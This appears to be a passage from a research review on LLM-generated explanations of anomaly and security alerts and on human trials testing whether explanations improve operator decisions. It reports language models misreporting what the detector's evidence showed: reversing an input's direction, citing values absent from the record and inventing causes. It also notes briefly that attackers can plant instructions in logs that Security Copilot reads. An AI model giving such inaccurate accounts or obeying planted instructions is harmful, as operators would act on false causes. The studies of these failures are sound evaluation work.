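A language model can easily get the direction of a change wrong, because a reading can be too low and still raise the anomaly score, as the tank level does here. If the record contains only "tank level: +55%", the model could write that the level is too high, and an operator who believed this might stop the pump. The record should therefore include the actual and expected readings.

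A language model can get the direction of an input's effect wrong even when it is given the sign. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one explanation of why a model rated a borrower as high-risk. The language model had received each input's contribution with its sign, but it wrote that the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a business venture all increased the risk, when all three had lowered it. Of the four claims the researchers could check, only the one about home ownership was right. The text also left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. The errors may have come from treating every input mentioned as support for the overall verdict. This single case gives no error rate, but the paper notes that the text was fluent and "would pass casual review".

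A language model can also cite evidence that the detector never had. *eX-NIDS* (2025) used GPT-4 and Llama3 to explain network traffic flagged as malicious. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 almost always referred to features that were in the record, but Llama3 did so only about 80% of the time. Some explanations cited values that did not match the record. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

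*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a simple way to detect such additions. The researchers trained the predictive model without protected personal attributes, so any mention of one in the explanation must have come from the language model. A plant could run a similar test by giving the language model a fact that the detector doesn't use, such as the shift supervisor's name, and counting how often the explanation presents it as a reason for the alert.

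### Causes from the manual and lost uncertainty

Retrieval helps because much of what operators need is outside the detector's data. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system, PAIEL, that adds information about network protocols and other context to the language model's prompt. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than those from a baseline model. But their judgement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to a detector, and the added documents can introduce new errors.

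For the leaking tank, the pump's manual might state that a worn bearing can raise the motor current. The language model could then write that a worn bearing is the likely cause. The manual supports the general statement but has no information about the condition of this bearing.

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains a model predicting whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model receives the SHAP contributions, a table of clinical thresholds, extracts from a medical terminology and the patient's notes. In a sample explanation, it attributes low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. That may be medically reasonable, but the predictive model only estimates the risk of death and does not diagnose fluid in the lungs. The statement could have come from the notes, the other documents or the language model's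 training, and a clinician reading the summary cannot tell which. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution, which makes it harder to separate the predictive model's evidence from the medical commentary.

The word "likely" in such a sentence is also a poor guide to uncertainty, because the record may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The explanation can also leave out real uncertainty. For the two connected tanks, attribution methods disagreed about how much of the score to give sensor 1, and "Sensor 1 is probably faulty" would hide that. It would be better to write "The two level sensors disagree; the data do not show which is wrong." The language model can write that reliably only if the record includes the disagreement, so the attribution step has to pass on more than a ranking.

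The display can also keep each sentence connected to its evidence. *NLLog* (2026) shows security analysts a ranked list of up to 15 sentences that describe log entries. Each sentence appears beside its contribution and an arrow showing whether it made the logs look more or less anomalous. The list is less pleasant to read than a paragraph, but an analyst can inspect the evidence for each statement without searching for it.

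### A claim-by-claim check

To check a text, a tester splits it into claims that can each be true or false, then looks for evidence for each one. Suppose the language model produces five claims about the leaking tank:

| Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|
| The inflow is above its expected value | Attribution record |
| The motor current of pump 2 is above its expected value | Attribution record |
| The inflow contributed more to the alert than the motor current did | Attribution record |
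| Pump 2 fills this tank | Plant documents |
| A worn bearing in the pump is the likely cause | Nothing |

The tester then calculates:

- supported claims = (3 + 1) / 5 = 80%
- share of the score covered = 20% + 10% = 30%

The second figure, coverage, is the sum of the contributions of the sensors that the text names and describes correctly. Here it is only 30%, because the text never mentions the tank level, which accounts for 55% of the score. Deleting the claim about the bearing would raise the first figure to 100% but leave coverage unchanged. Every remaining claim would be supported, but the operator would read about a healthy pump and not about the leaking tank. Adding "The tank level is 0.8 metres below its expected value" would raise coverage to 85%.

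Coverage applies only to attributions that add up to the score. It measures how much of the detector's evidence the text includes, not whether the text names the root cause.

The 80% also needs to be broken down, because the attribution supports only three of the five claims, or 60%. The claim that the pump fills the tank is true and useful, but it describes the plant, so it doesn't count toward fidelity. Testers should also separate claims with no evidence from claims the evidence contradicts, such as those about the borrower's age and income.

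Claims also differ in importance. Only the unsupported claim about the bearing indicates what to repair, so its harm could outweigh the benefit of the other four. Blocking any text with an unsupported cause or instruction seems safer than accepting every text that scores at least 80%.

Naming an input is also much easier than describing it correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the explanation for the same data 30 times and compared each version with slightly varied SHAP values. On average, the inputs named in the text accounted for 94% of the contributions from the most important inputs, but the text gave the name, value and direction correctly for only 72% of the required items. The varied SHAP values may explain some of the shortfall, because the language model had seen only the original ones. Still, the 94% figure alone would make the text look much more complete than it was.

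### How often the text contradicts the attribution

He and Martens (2026) ran a larger test in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. They trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including ones on exam results, credit ratings and strokes, and took 20 cases from each. For each case, a language model received a table of SHAP contributions and had to explain the four most important inputs in at most ten sentences. A second language model extracted the rank, direction and value that the text gave for each input, and ordinary code compared these with the table.

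In the starting set, written by DeepSeek-V3, 31 of 100 texts contained at least one error, although only about 5% of the 1,200 items checked were wrong. Accuracy was 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for direction and 99.0% for value. He and Martens deliberately used the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, so these error rates are not typical of that model.

They then had a language model revise the texts twice, with different kinds of feedback. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

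| Feedback | Texts with reported errors at the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items were wrong | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| How to correct them, written by code | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| How to correct them, written by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Corrections by code, plus advice on smoother prose | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Corrections by a language model, plus advice on smoother prose | 30 | 20 | 28 |

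The table starts at 30 instead of 31 because the checker gave slightly different results when it read the same texts again.

Checking and revising clearly helped, but advice on style undid most of the gain. The adviser sometimes suggested grouping similar inputs, which changed their apparent order of importance, or reversing an input's stated effect to fit common sense. The damage was mostly to the ranking, whose accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0% in the last row, while accuracy on direction rose from 95.8% to 98.0%. An operator might not mind reading about the second most important sensor first, so 28 imperfect texts may be less serious than they sound. Style editing should still come before the final check, so that the checker sees the version the operator will read.

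The best form of feedback depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, feedback that only identified the wrong items left 14 texts with reported errors, while feedback that explained how to correct them left 5. He and Martens think stronger models could find the right values in the original prompt. For a new system, it is probably simplest to supply the correct values and test whether the model uses them.

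Some errors came from associations the language model had learned. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam, but the text described it as a disadvantage. This could be a bigger problem for alerts, because anomalous readings often contradict what people expect and what manuals describe. If a pump's current falls when its load rises, that unexpected fall may be the most useful fact in the explanation.

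The automatic check counts a vague word such as "many" as a correct value, so a language model can avoid errors by leaving out numbers. The check also sometimes misreads words such as "slightly" and "minor", which don't indicate a clear order. A majority vote among five language models reduced these misreadings but did not remove them, and in four of the 18 remaining cases all five models misread the text. He and Martens examined the texts that the checker had rejected but did not systematically look for errors in those it had accepted, so the remaining three could be an undercount.

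The check also does not detect invented reasons. One text said that a football team's 22 fouls had hurt its chances, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline". The attribution supports the effect of the fouls but contains nothing about discipline. He and Martens count this text as arguably faithful because its ranks, directions and values fit the table. A claim-by-claim check would mark the remark about discipline as unsupported. But a text that passes this check is only shown to match the attribution, so if the attribution misrepresents the detector, the text will too.

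Asking another language model for an overall grade can hide these problems. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one to grade their written explanations and the plain SHAP results on a scale from 0 to 1. The written explanations averaged 0.81 and SHAP averaged 0.56. Nearly all the difference came from plausibility, usefulness and how easily a reader could make sense of the result, while the grades for faithfulness were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. No clinicians took part. High grades also don't show that a text helps anyone. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that highly rated explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, although the readers were also language models.

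Ordinary code can avoid many of these errors. A template can print "Tank level 1.2 m, expected 2.0 m, 55% of the score" without changing the direction or inventing a value. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used code this way for the sections on inputs and contributions, then gave the results to the language model. A smaller model they tried still sometimes reported that the patient was receiving two heart drugs when the record showed otherwise. It would be safer to display the code's sentences directly and use the language model only to summarise logs and documents.

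### Microsoft's deployment

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that applies a language model to security alerts at a much larger scale, and is available to tens of thousands of organisations. Unlike the systems above, it raises alerts itself. It starts from incidents that other detectors have opened, gathers related events into a timeline, and looks for evidence for and against an attack. If it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts missed, it issues a new alert with a severity rating, a written description and advice on what to do.

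Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts. They judged 871 correct and 217 wrong:

- precision = 871 / (871 + 217) = 80.1%

The system used GPT-4.1 during this period. Precision was lower for alerts about an attacker's first entry (72.9%) than for alerts about what attackers did afterwards (81.0%), probably because early signs are sparse and resemble unusual but legitimate logins. Customers graded only some alerts, so precision across all alerts may have been higher or lower.

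This is a good result in a field where most alerts are false, but it covers only whether the alerts were correct, not whether their descriptions were accurate. Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password, but the description says the intruder used an infected email attachment. A customer who confirms the intrusion would mark the alert as correct, so the false description would not affect precision. Freitas and Gharib report that most of the wrong alerts came from ambiguous but real evidence, harmless administrative work that resembled an attack, or unclear customer feedback. The description of such an alert could report every log entry accurately even though the alert was wrong.

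If Microsoft replaced every description with "Suspicious activity detected", precision would stay at 80.1% as long as customers gave the same grades. However, a convincing description could persuade some customers to confirm a false alert, so more persuasive descriptions could raise precision without any improvement in fidelity.

The system requires each alert to have supporting evidence from the timeline and suppresses alerts that fail its checks. It also has to guard against instructions hidden in the data, since attackers can control some of what appears in logs. But Freitas and Gharib don't report how many of the claims in the descriptions are supported by the evidence. They report that 0.46% of the language model's responses failed a validation check, which tests whether the output has the required structure. Microsoft's experts also reviewed 1,764 alerts, but they judged whether each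 alert added something new to the incident.

The stored evidence would make it practical to check each statement in a description against the logs. Reviewers could do this for a random sample of alerts, including ungraded ones. They should include alerts that customers marked as wrong, because a description that showed how weak the evidence was could have helped customers dismiss those alerts sooner.

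## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can match the logs in every detail without changing the operator's decision. To measure its usefulness, researchers have to give operators comparable alerts with and without the explanation, then compare how many mistakes they make and how long they take.

### How to run a trial

An explanation usually arrives with a score or a verdict, which can change the decision by itself. A trial therefore needs at least three conditions:

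| Condition | What the operator sees | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The readings, logs and history for the alert | |
| Data and score | The same, plus the anomaly score | The effect of the score |
| Data, score and explanation | The same, plus the explanation | The effect of the explanation |

Researchers sometimes leave out the condition in which people see the prediction without an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists looked for the risk of low blood oxygen in recordings of past operations. The anaesthetists did better with a prediction and a SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. Since nobody saw the prediction by itself,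 the explanation could have contributed all of the improvement or none of it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) lists studies of medical diagnosis, data annotation and deception detection in which people with an explained AI system were also more accurate than people alone. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction either.

With the conditions settled, a designer could proceed as follows:

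1. Choose a decision that operators really make, and give them all the options they normally have.
2. Draw past alerts with known outcomes, in the proportions in which they occur, and leave out any that the participants have seen.
3. Agree on the cost of each kind of mistake, and choose one main measure before the trial starts.
4. Assign alerts to conditions at random. If each operator works in several conditions, vary the order.
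5. Record whether each decision was right, how long it took, and how many of the detector's errors the operator caught.
6. Add a condition with a fake explanation, such as randomly chosen sensors, to check whether the content matters.
7. Interview the operators afterwards about how they used the explanations.

The participants should be operators who do the job. Students and online workers are easier to recruit, but they lack the routines and background knowledge that an explanation has to improve on.

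### The first fraud trial

Two trials at one online retailer, with the same three professional fraud analysts, show how much these choices matter. The retailer's model scores each payment for fraud risk. The system automatically approves most low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used 1,300 past payments from that middle band. For 200 of them, the analysts saw only the data, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six inputs, shown in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

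| Condition | Right decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so with the score the analysts did about as well as a coin flip. Adding explanations to the score recovered between five and nine points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose the number of payments to detect a difference of 15 points, so their trial could easily have missed a real gain of five to nine points.

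Surprisingly, seeing the score made the experts' decisions worse. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the model was of little help because all the payments came from the range where it was least certain. The artificial share of fraud may also have contributed. With the score, the analysts approved 77% of the payments, as if fraud were fairly rare. Even if every payment they declined had been fraudulent, they would have been right only 73% of the time.

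### The rebuilt trial

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with payments the analysts had not seen and made the design more like the analysts' real job.

| Design choice | 2021 trial | Rebuilt trial | What the change altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate | Approving everything would now be right 85% of the time |
| Main measure | Accuracy and error rates | Share of possible revenue lost | Missed fraud and expensive payments count for more |
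| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate | Analysts can act on their doubts, at a cost in time |
| Fake explanations | None | Random inputs and irrelevant inputs | The effect of the content can be separated from the effect of having something to read |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | The trial can detect smaller differences |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | Confidence can be compared with and without explanations |
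| Interviews | None | All three analysts | The researchers learn how analysts used the explanations |

The new main measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it works out as

- regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

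The 4 stands for the payment plus future purchases worth three times as much. A declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, so wrongly declining a payment has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The 3 for missed fraud covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud, and is based on the analysts' judgement. With these costs, an analyst should decline a payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or 21%.

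An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition of the trial. But if all payments were the same size, this would lose 13% of the possible revenue, more than was lost in any condition, so ranking policies by accuracy would put the one that loses the most revenue first.

| Condition | Regret | Right decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
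|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

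This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points. Regret hardly changed, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught no more fraud. They were also 28 seconds faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that every escalation produced a correct decision and took an extra ten minutes, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of those seconds.

The explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by 14, and both differences were significant. Irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, slowed them by 11 seconds and led to about the same regret as SHAP. So at least some of the delay seems to come from having more to read.

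The interviews support this. In a longer preprint of the same study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) report that one analyst carefully checked each explanation against the data, while another stopped using explanations that made no sense. The analysts wanted to see how the highlighted inputs compared with their team's past decisions, and they wanted the important information in one window so they could stop scrolling.

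The evidence against the explanations is weaker than it may appear from the table. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in the share of fraud caught. The fall from 49% to around 39% could be due to chance or to real harm from the explanations. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data, then the score, the real explanations and the fake ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end, which would make the fake ones look better.

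Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the earlier trial, which they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two trials had largely similar results for explanations, since neither found a reliable improvement over the score alone. Their results differed for the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one trial and raised it in the other. The share of fraud is a likely reason, but the researchers changed too many other things between the trials to establish this.

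### What ratings leave out

The explanations would have done well in a satisfaction survey. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest regret. They rated the information as good for 54% of payments with the score alone and 68% with LIME. Confidence and perceived quality were lower with the fake explanations, so the analysts could apparently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

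Ratings of one part of a display can also depend on another. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, ran an experiment in Turin with 92 people, mostly engineering students, who operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
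| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Recommended actions |

Each participant handled three faults, such as a failed pressure control on a tank, and rated the support after each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, group 1 rated how well the support helped them tell alarm priorities apart at 2.2 to 2.8, while the other groups rated it at 3.6 to 4.4. Lower ratings from group 1 were to be expected because it had no priority colours.

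Groups 1 and 2 used the same paper procedures, but after the second fault group 1 rated them 4.05 and group 2 rated them 4.57, a statistically significant difference. Because the procedures were identical, their quality cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the coloured alarms made it easier to find the right page. The difference could also be due to chance, because Amazu and colleagues made 27 such comparisons.

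Amazu and colleagues left the participants' performance for later analysis. In a related paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues report that AI support can improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators may become less aware of what is happening in the plant as they come to depend on the support. These findings concern recommendations, so to test explanations the researchers would need another group that received the same recommendations with reasons.

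### Guessing the model's output

In forward simulation, another common test, researchers hide the model's output and ask people to predict it from the explanation. A correct prediction suggests that the person understands the model, but operators rarely need to predict a detector's output. An analyst might correctly predict that the words "drop table" will trigger an alarm and still not know whether they came from an attack or a furniture advertisement. The preprint by Amarasinghe and colleagues cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task.

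Forward simulation has another problem when participants know the plant well. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators from a mining company and a pulp mill. The dashboard showed a forecast of a key process value, the importance of each sensor and the sensors' recent history. They covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to point to where the line would go.

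Only four of the 13 operators counted in this part of the results relied on the explanations. The others looked at the sensors they use every day and predicted what the plant would do. If the model's forecast was accurate, these operators could match it without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including a balanced number of right and wrong forecasts, so that operators who predict the plant's behavior would not always match the model.

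The exercise was still useful for improving the dashboard. All eight operators in the mining group had trouble finding what they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the display lacked sensors they normally rely on. The operators also used the importance chart to decide which sensors to open. But Brorsson and colleagues did not measure whether anyone ran the process better or faster with the explanations, so the study provides little evidence about their usefulness.

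### Two trials with better results

Some trials have found that explanations help. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, asked 30 people to diagnose anomalies with help from an AI agent. They randomly assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

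Participants performed better with the explanations, as measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken. They also reported greater confidence, trust and awareness of the situation. The comparison is a good test of what explanations add to an AI agent's advice, because each person received recommendations in both sessions and only the explanations differed. However, there was no session with data alone, so the comparison can't show whether people did better with the agent than without it.

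The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. With three accuracy levels and only 30 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation improves decisions when it rises with explanations but doesn't clearly follow accuracy.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which information to show with a network alert. The assistant learned what to select from simulated analysts. Thirteen people classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all available inputs, with only those the assistant selected, and with the option to switch between the two.

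| Condition | Right decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 65.4% | 187 | 5.23 |
| Selected inputs only | 86.5% | 142 | 4.95 |
| Free to switch | 65.4% | 183 | 4.94 |

With the selected inputs, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points and time fell by 24%. Average trust in the explanations was slightly lower, so measuring only trust would not have revealed the improvement.

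However, participants seem to have had SHAP explanations in every condition. The trial therefore mainly tests whether showing less helps, rather than whether having an explanation helps. The explanations gave evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer, and participants could compare them with typical values from past data.

The large percentages also come from few decisions. Thirteen people each judged four alerts per condition, so the increase in accuracy was from 34 correct decisions out of 52 to 45. Seven of the 11 additional correct decisions came from one kind of case, a false positive about which the AI system had low confidence. Nobody classified that case correctly with all inputs, but seven of the 13 people did with the selected ones. This could be a valuable improvement because false alarms are so common, but the main comparison used only eight different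 alerts.

Only one of the participants had used an intrusion detection system before. Singh and colleagues say trials with working analysts are still to come. The option to switch was meant mainly for experts, and the whole gain disappeared when non-experts had it. That condition always came last, so fatigue may partly explain the loss.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in how much participants had to read. ContextBuddy removed inputs from the screen, while the fraud explanations added six lines to a screen that already contained the underlying data. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the analysts learned little from its explanations. An explanation of an unfamiliar fault could show an operator a connection between the symptoms and the cause that they would not have found themselves. This might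 be why explanations helped in the diagnosis experiment by Dutta and colleagues.

Experience probably also affects how much explanations help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received correct advice about X-rays, with or without marks on the image. They were most accurate when the advice included marks and was labelled as coming from an AI system, and physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably more than specialists. An experiment on skin conditions, covered in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), also found different effects on clinicians and lay people. A result from students may therefore overstate the benefit to an experienced control-room team, though it could be a fair guide for new staff.

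The choice of cases also matters. The fraud analysts mainly saw payments the model was unsure about, for which an accurate explanation can only show why the evidence is mixed. In the X-ray experiment, all the advice was correct, which most favours explanations that make people follow advice. Neither set of cases represents the full range of alerts that a plant's detector would send.

### How many decisions a trial needs

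Small trials can miss useful improvements. Suppose operators currently make the right decision on 80% of alerts, and an explanation would raise this to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive result, each condition needs

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900 decisions

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Testing three conditions takes about 2,700 decisions, or 225 hours of work at five minutes per decision. Detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as many decisions.

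The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. They are not if one operator makes many of them, because a careful operator tends to be right in case after case. If each operator works in only one condition and makes m decisions, the usual correction is

- decisions needed = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The number ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from lasting differences between operators. Even a modest value of 0.05 has a large effect:

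| Decisions per operator | Decisions per condition | Operators per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,305 | 131 |
| 30 | 2,205 | 74 |
| 100 | 5,355 | 54 |

In this example, each condition needs at least 45 operators, no matter how many decisions each operator makes. Few plants or security centres have that many.

A small team can do better by having every operator work in every condition. Twelve analysts, the number in the triage study by Moosmann and colleagues, could each decide 75 alerts per condition, for a total of 900 decisions per condition. Differences in skill would largely cancel out because each comparison would involve the same people. The trial would still need somewhat more than 900 decisions per condition if explanations help some analysts more than others. The analysts should also see many different alerts, because one unusual alert shown to all twelve would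 count twelve times.

A trial needs more cases when real anomalies are rare. If the trial is mainly meant to test whether operators catch more real problems, the 900 decisions must all concern real problems. That takes 6,000 payments per condition at the retailer's 15% fraud rate, or more than 11,000 alerts where 8% are real. Adding real cases would shorten the trial, but it would also change what operators expect, as may have happened in the first fraud trial. One compromise is to run the main trial at realistic rates, add a separate session with more real anomalies, and report the results for real and false alerts separately.

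## When the alert or its explanation is wrong

Explanations can raise the share of correct decisions even while operators catch fewer of the system's mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to analyze the cases where the system was wrong separately. They also have to distinguish wrong alerts from wrong explanations, because either can occur without the other.

### Four cases

An alert can be right while its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a detector raises an alert because the level in a water tank is 0.8 metres below its expected value, and the tank's pump is healthy. The alert is right if the tank is leaking and wrong if a maintenance crew is draining it for cleaning. In both cases, an explanation that points to the low level is right, and one that blames a worn pump bearing is wrong.

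| Alert | Explanation | What a good operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the tank is leaking | Right: low level | Confirms the level and sends someone to the tank |
| Right: the tank is leaking | Wrong: worn bearing | Finds the pump healthy, keeps the alert open and looks elsewhere |
| Wrong: a crew is draining the tank | Right: low level | Finds the cleaning job in the schedule and dismisses the alert |
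| Wrong: a crew is draining the tank | Wrong: worn bearing | Dismisses the alert and reports both mistakes |

The second and third rows are the hardest cases. In the second, an operator who finds the pump healthy may conclude that the whole alert was false and leave the tank leaking. In the third, a crew is draining the tank, so the level really is low, and checking the explanation against the readings gives the operator no reason to dismiss the alert. The operator can tell that it is false only from information outside the alert, here the cleaning schedule.

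### Overreliance and underreliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe overreliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI system and underreliance as rejecting right advice. As rates, these are

- overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

The output can be the alert itself or a recommended decision, such as "escalate" or "close". Suppose a system recommends one of these two decisions for each of 100 alerts and is right 90 times. Without explanations, operators accept 85% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

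| Per 100 alerts | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught) | 6 | 3 |
| **Right decisions** | **82.5** | **88.5** |
| Right outputs rejected | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (errors not caught) | 4 | 7 |

Overall accuracy rises by six points, even though operators catch only half as many errors as before. Nine out of ten outputs are right, so a small fall in underreliance raises accuracy more than a large rise in overreliance lowers it.

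Whether the explanations are worth having depends on what the mistakes cost. They prevent nine wrong rejections and let three more errors through, so they do net harm once an uncaught error costs more than three times as much as a wrongly rejected alert. If a wrong rejection wastes ten minutes and an uncaught error leaves an intruder in the network, the real ratio is far higher than three. In general,

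- break-even cost ratio = (share of right outputs × rise in their acceptance) / (share of wrong outputs × rise in their acceptance)

which here is (0.9 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.30) = 3.

The result is very different if the output is a raw alert and only 8% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example. With the same acceptance rates, correct decisions would fall from 62 to 35 per 100 alerts. Operators would act on 0.8 more real alerts, but also on about 28 more false ones. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a real anomaly is about 35 times as harmful as acting on a false alert.

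The overreliance rate has a weakness, since an operator who would have made the same mistake alone also counts as overrelying. Raees and Papangelis describe two stricter measures, which require people to decide once before they see the output and again afterwards:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the system's right answer / all wrong first answers for which the system was right
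- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers for which the system was wrong

Twenty of the 22 experiments collected decisions in steps like this. This method shows the system's influence more clearly, but few operators work this way, and having to answer before seeing the system's output may change how they use it.

### Lay people, physicians and skin images

On 4 August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two experiments on AI-assisted diagnosis of skin conditions, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI system that was wrong on two of them. Everyone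 saw the system's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The AI system raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. These are the changes in percentage points for each kind of support:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
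|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best result in the last column, but it also reduced accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on those it got wrong. With ten right outputs for every two wrong ones, it does net harm if accepting a wrong output is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the two effects stayed the same, it would also lower average accuracy for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. The four kinds of support did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the extra loss from written explanations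 when the AI was wrong was significant.

The written explanations seldom invented features and more often applied a real criterion to an ambiguous image. For one irregular but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma, the explanation was that the two halves did not match. A lay person could see the mismatch but had no way of knowing that it wasn't enough to diagnose melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

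In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in an image without a list of options. The AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points on average. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them from its errors.

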